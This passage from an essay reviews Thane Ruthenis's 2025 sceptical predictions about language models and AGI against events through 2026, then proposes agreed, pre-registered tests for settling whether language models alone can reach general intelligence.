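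A weaker version of his argument still holds. Alaswad and colleagues point out that many states of the world can lead to the same sentence, so text alone may not determine which one the writer saw. "The cup is on the table" is true wherever on the table the cup is, but a robot that has to pick it up needs its exact position. More text reduces this uncertainty but might not eliminate it.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, made a longer list of predictions in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). Ruthenis expected that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI.

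| Prediction from March 2025 | Events up to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements and meaningless jumps in benchmarks | GPT-6 Astra solved the last open problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier | Wrong about the models, though he was writing about larger pretraining runs |
| Models will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | The hardest tier, added in July 2025, lasted until September 2026 | Too optimistic about AI |
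| Much longer reasoning will not lead to models solving mathematics | Models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but other famous problems remain open | Mostly wrong |
| Reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond work that is easy to check | Scores on freelance projects rose sharply, but six models failed Epoch AI's office tasks | Partly wrong |
| Reports of AI innovations will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Outside mathematicians confirmed several major results | Wrong |
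| In the 2030s language models will be useful tools, not AGI | | Open |

Ruthenis was right that METR's tasks were cleaner than real work, as METR itself says. He also wrote that if models solved mathematics, his other predictions might no longer hold. Models haven't solved all of mathematics, but they have come much closer than he expected, so by his own standard he should now be less confident.

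When a reader asked what would change his mind, Ruthenis pointed to a list of achievements. Another reader complained that he had come close to saying he would change his mind once language models were AGI. A third defended the list because people have often been wrong about which tasks require general intelligence, but admitted that there might be no clear warning until the last moment. A sceptic who names only final achievements can't be proved wrong early or learn much from intermediate results.

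Supporters have also made predictions that failed. In 2020, some expected that a much larger GPT, trained only to predict text, would be enough to reach general AI. GPT-4.5, in early 2025, was the closest test of this. Ruthenis called it subtly better than GPT-4, mainly at writing and emotional intelligence, and noted reports that it had disappointed OpenAI. Developers got larger gains from reinforcement learning, so nobody has tested the forecast at a much larger scale.

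So the sceptics were too pessimistic about what language models would do, and the early supporters underestimated what else the models would need. Both errors are compatible with the narrow claim as defined at the end of 2026, which includes the additional methods that led to the models' successes. But that definition was written after those successes, so they can't be treated as predictions that came true.

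### When language models take over their rivals' methods

Developers add whatever works to language models, which makes every test harder to interpret. For example, *Test-Time Self-Distillation* uses SDPO to let a language model keep learning from failed attempts at a problem, well beyond the length of its context window. If a model with this addition learned a job over six months, a supporter would say a language model had passed the test, while a sceptic would say it had passed because it finally had continual learning. Ruthenis's forecast is hard to test for the same reason, because he thought the missing approach might be a "slight tweak" to the architecture of language models.

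The effect on the likelihood ratio can be large. Take the test with a 60% chance of success under the narrow claim and 15% under the broad claim alone. Suppose that, if only the broad claim is true, there is a 50% chance that developers will add the missing part and still call the result a language model. With the part added, it also passes 60% of the time. The second probability rises to

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.375

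and the ratio falls from 4 to 1.6.

Fixing the terms before the test prevents this. *The Einstein Test*, a proposal for judging whether AI can make transformative discoveries, requires developers to submit the system's architecture and training procedure first. A committee then chooses a historical breakthrough and provides the knowledge that existed before it, so nobody can design the system around the answer. According to MINT Research, CRUX's researchers took the simpler precaution of recording their own predictions before the agents started work.

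To test the two claims, a supporter and a sceptic would need to agree on a computing budget, a deadline and a dated list of the training methods that count as language modelling. They would also need to agree on the scaffold, since changing two software settings tripled GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3. If the system included something disputed, such as training on video or a new learning rule, the developers could train a second version without it. Passes by both versions would support the narrow claim, but if only the full version passed, the result would support only the broad claim.

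Each side should also write down how likely it thinks the test is to succeed. If the supporter writes 70% and the sceptic 20%, a success multiplies the odds in favour of the supporter's claim by 3.5, and neither can later say they expected it all along. If both write 90%, the test is unlikely to settle their disagreement, and they should spend the money on a different one.
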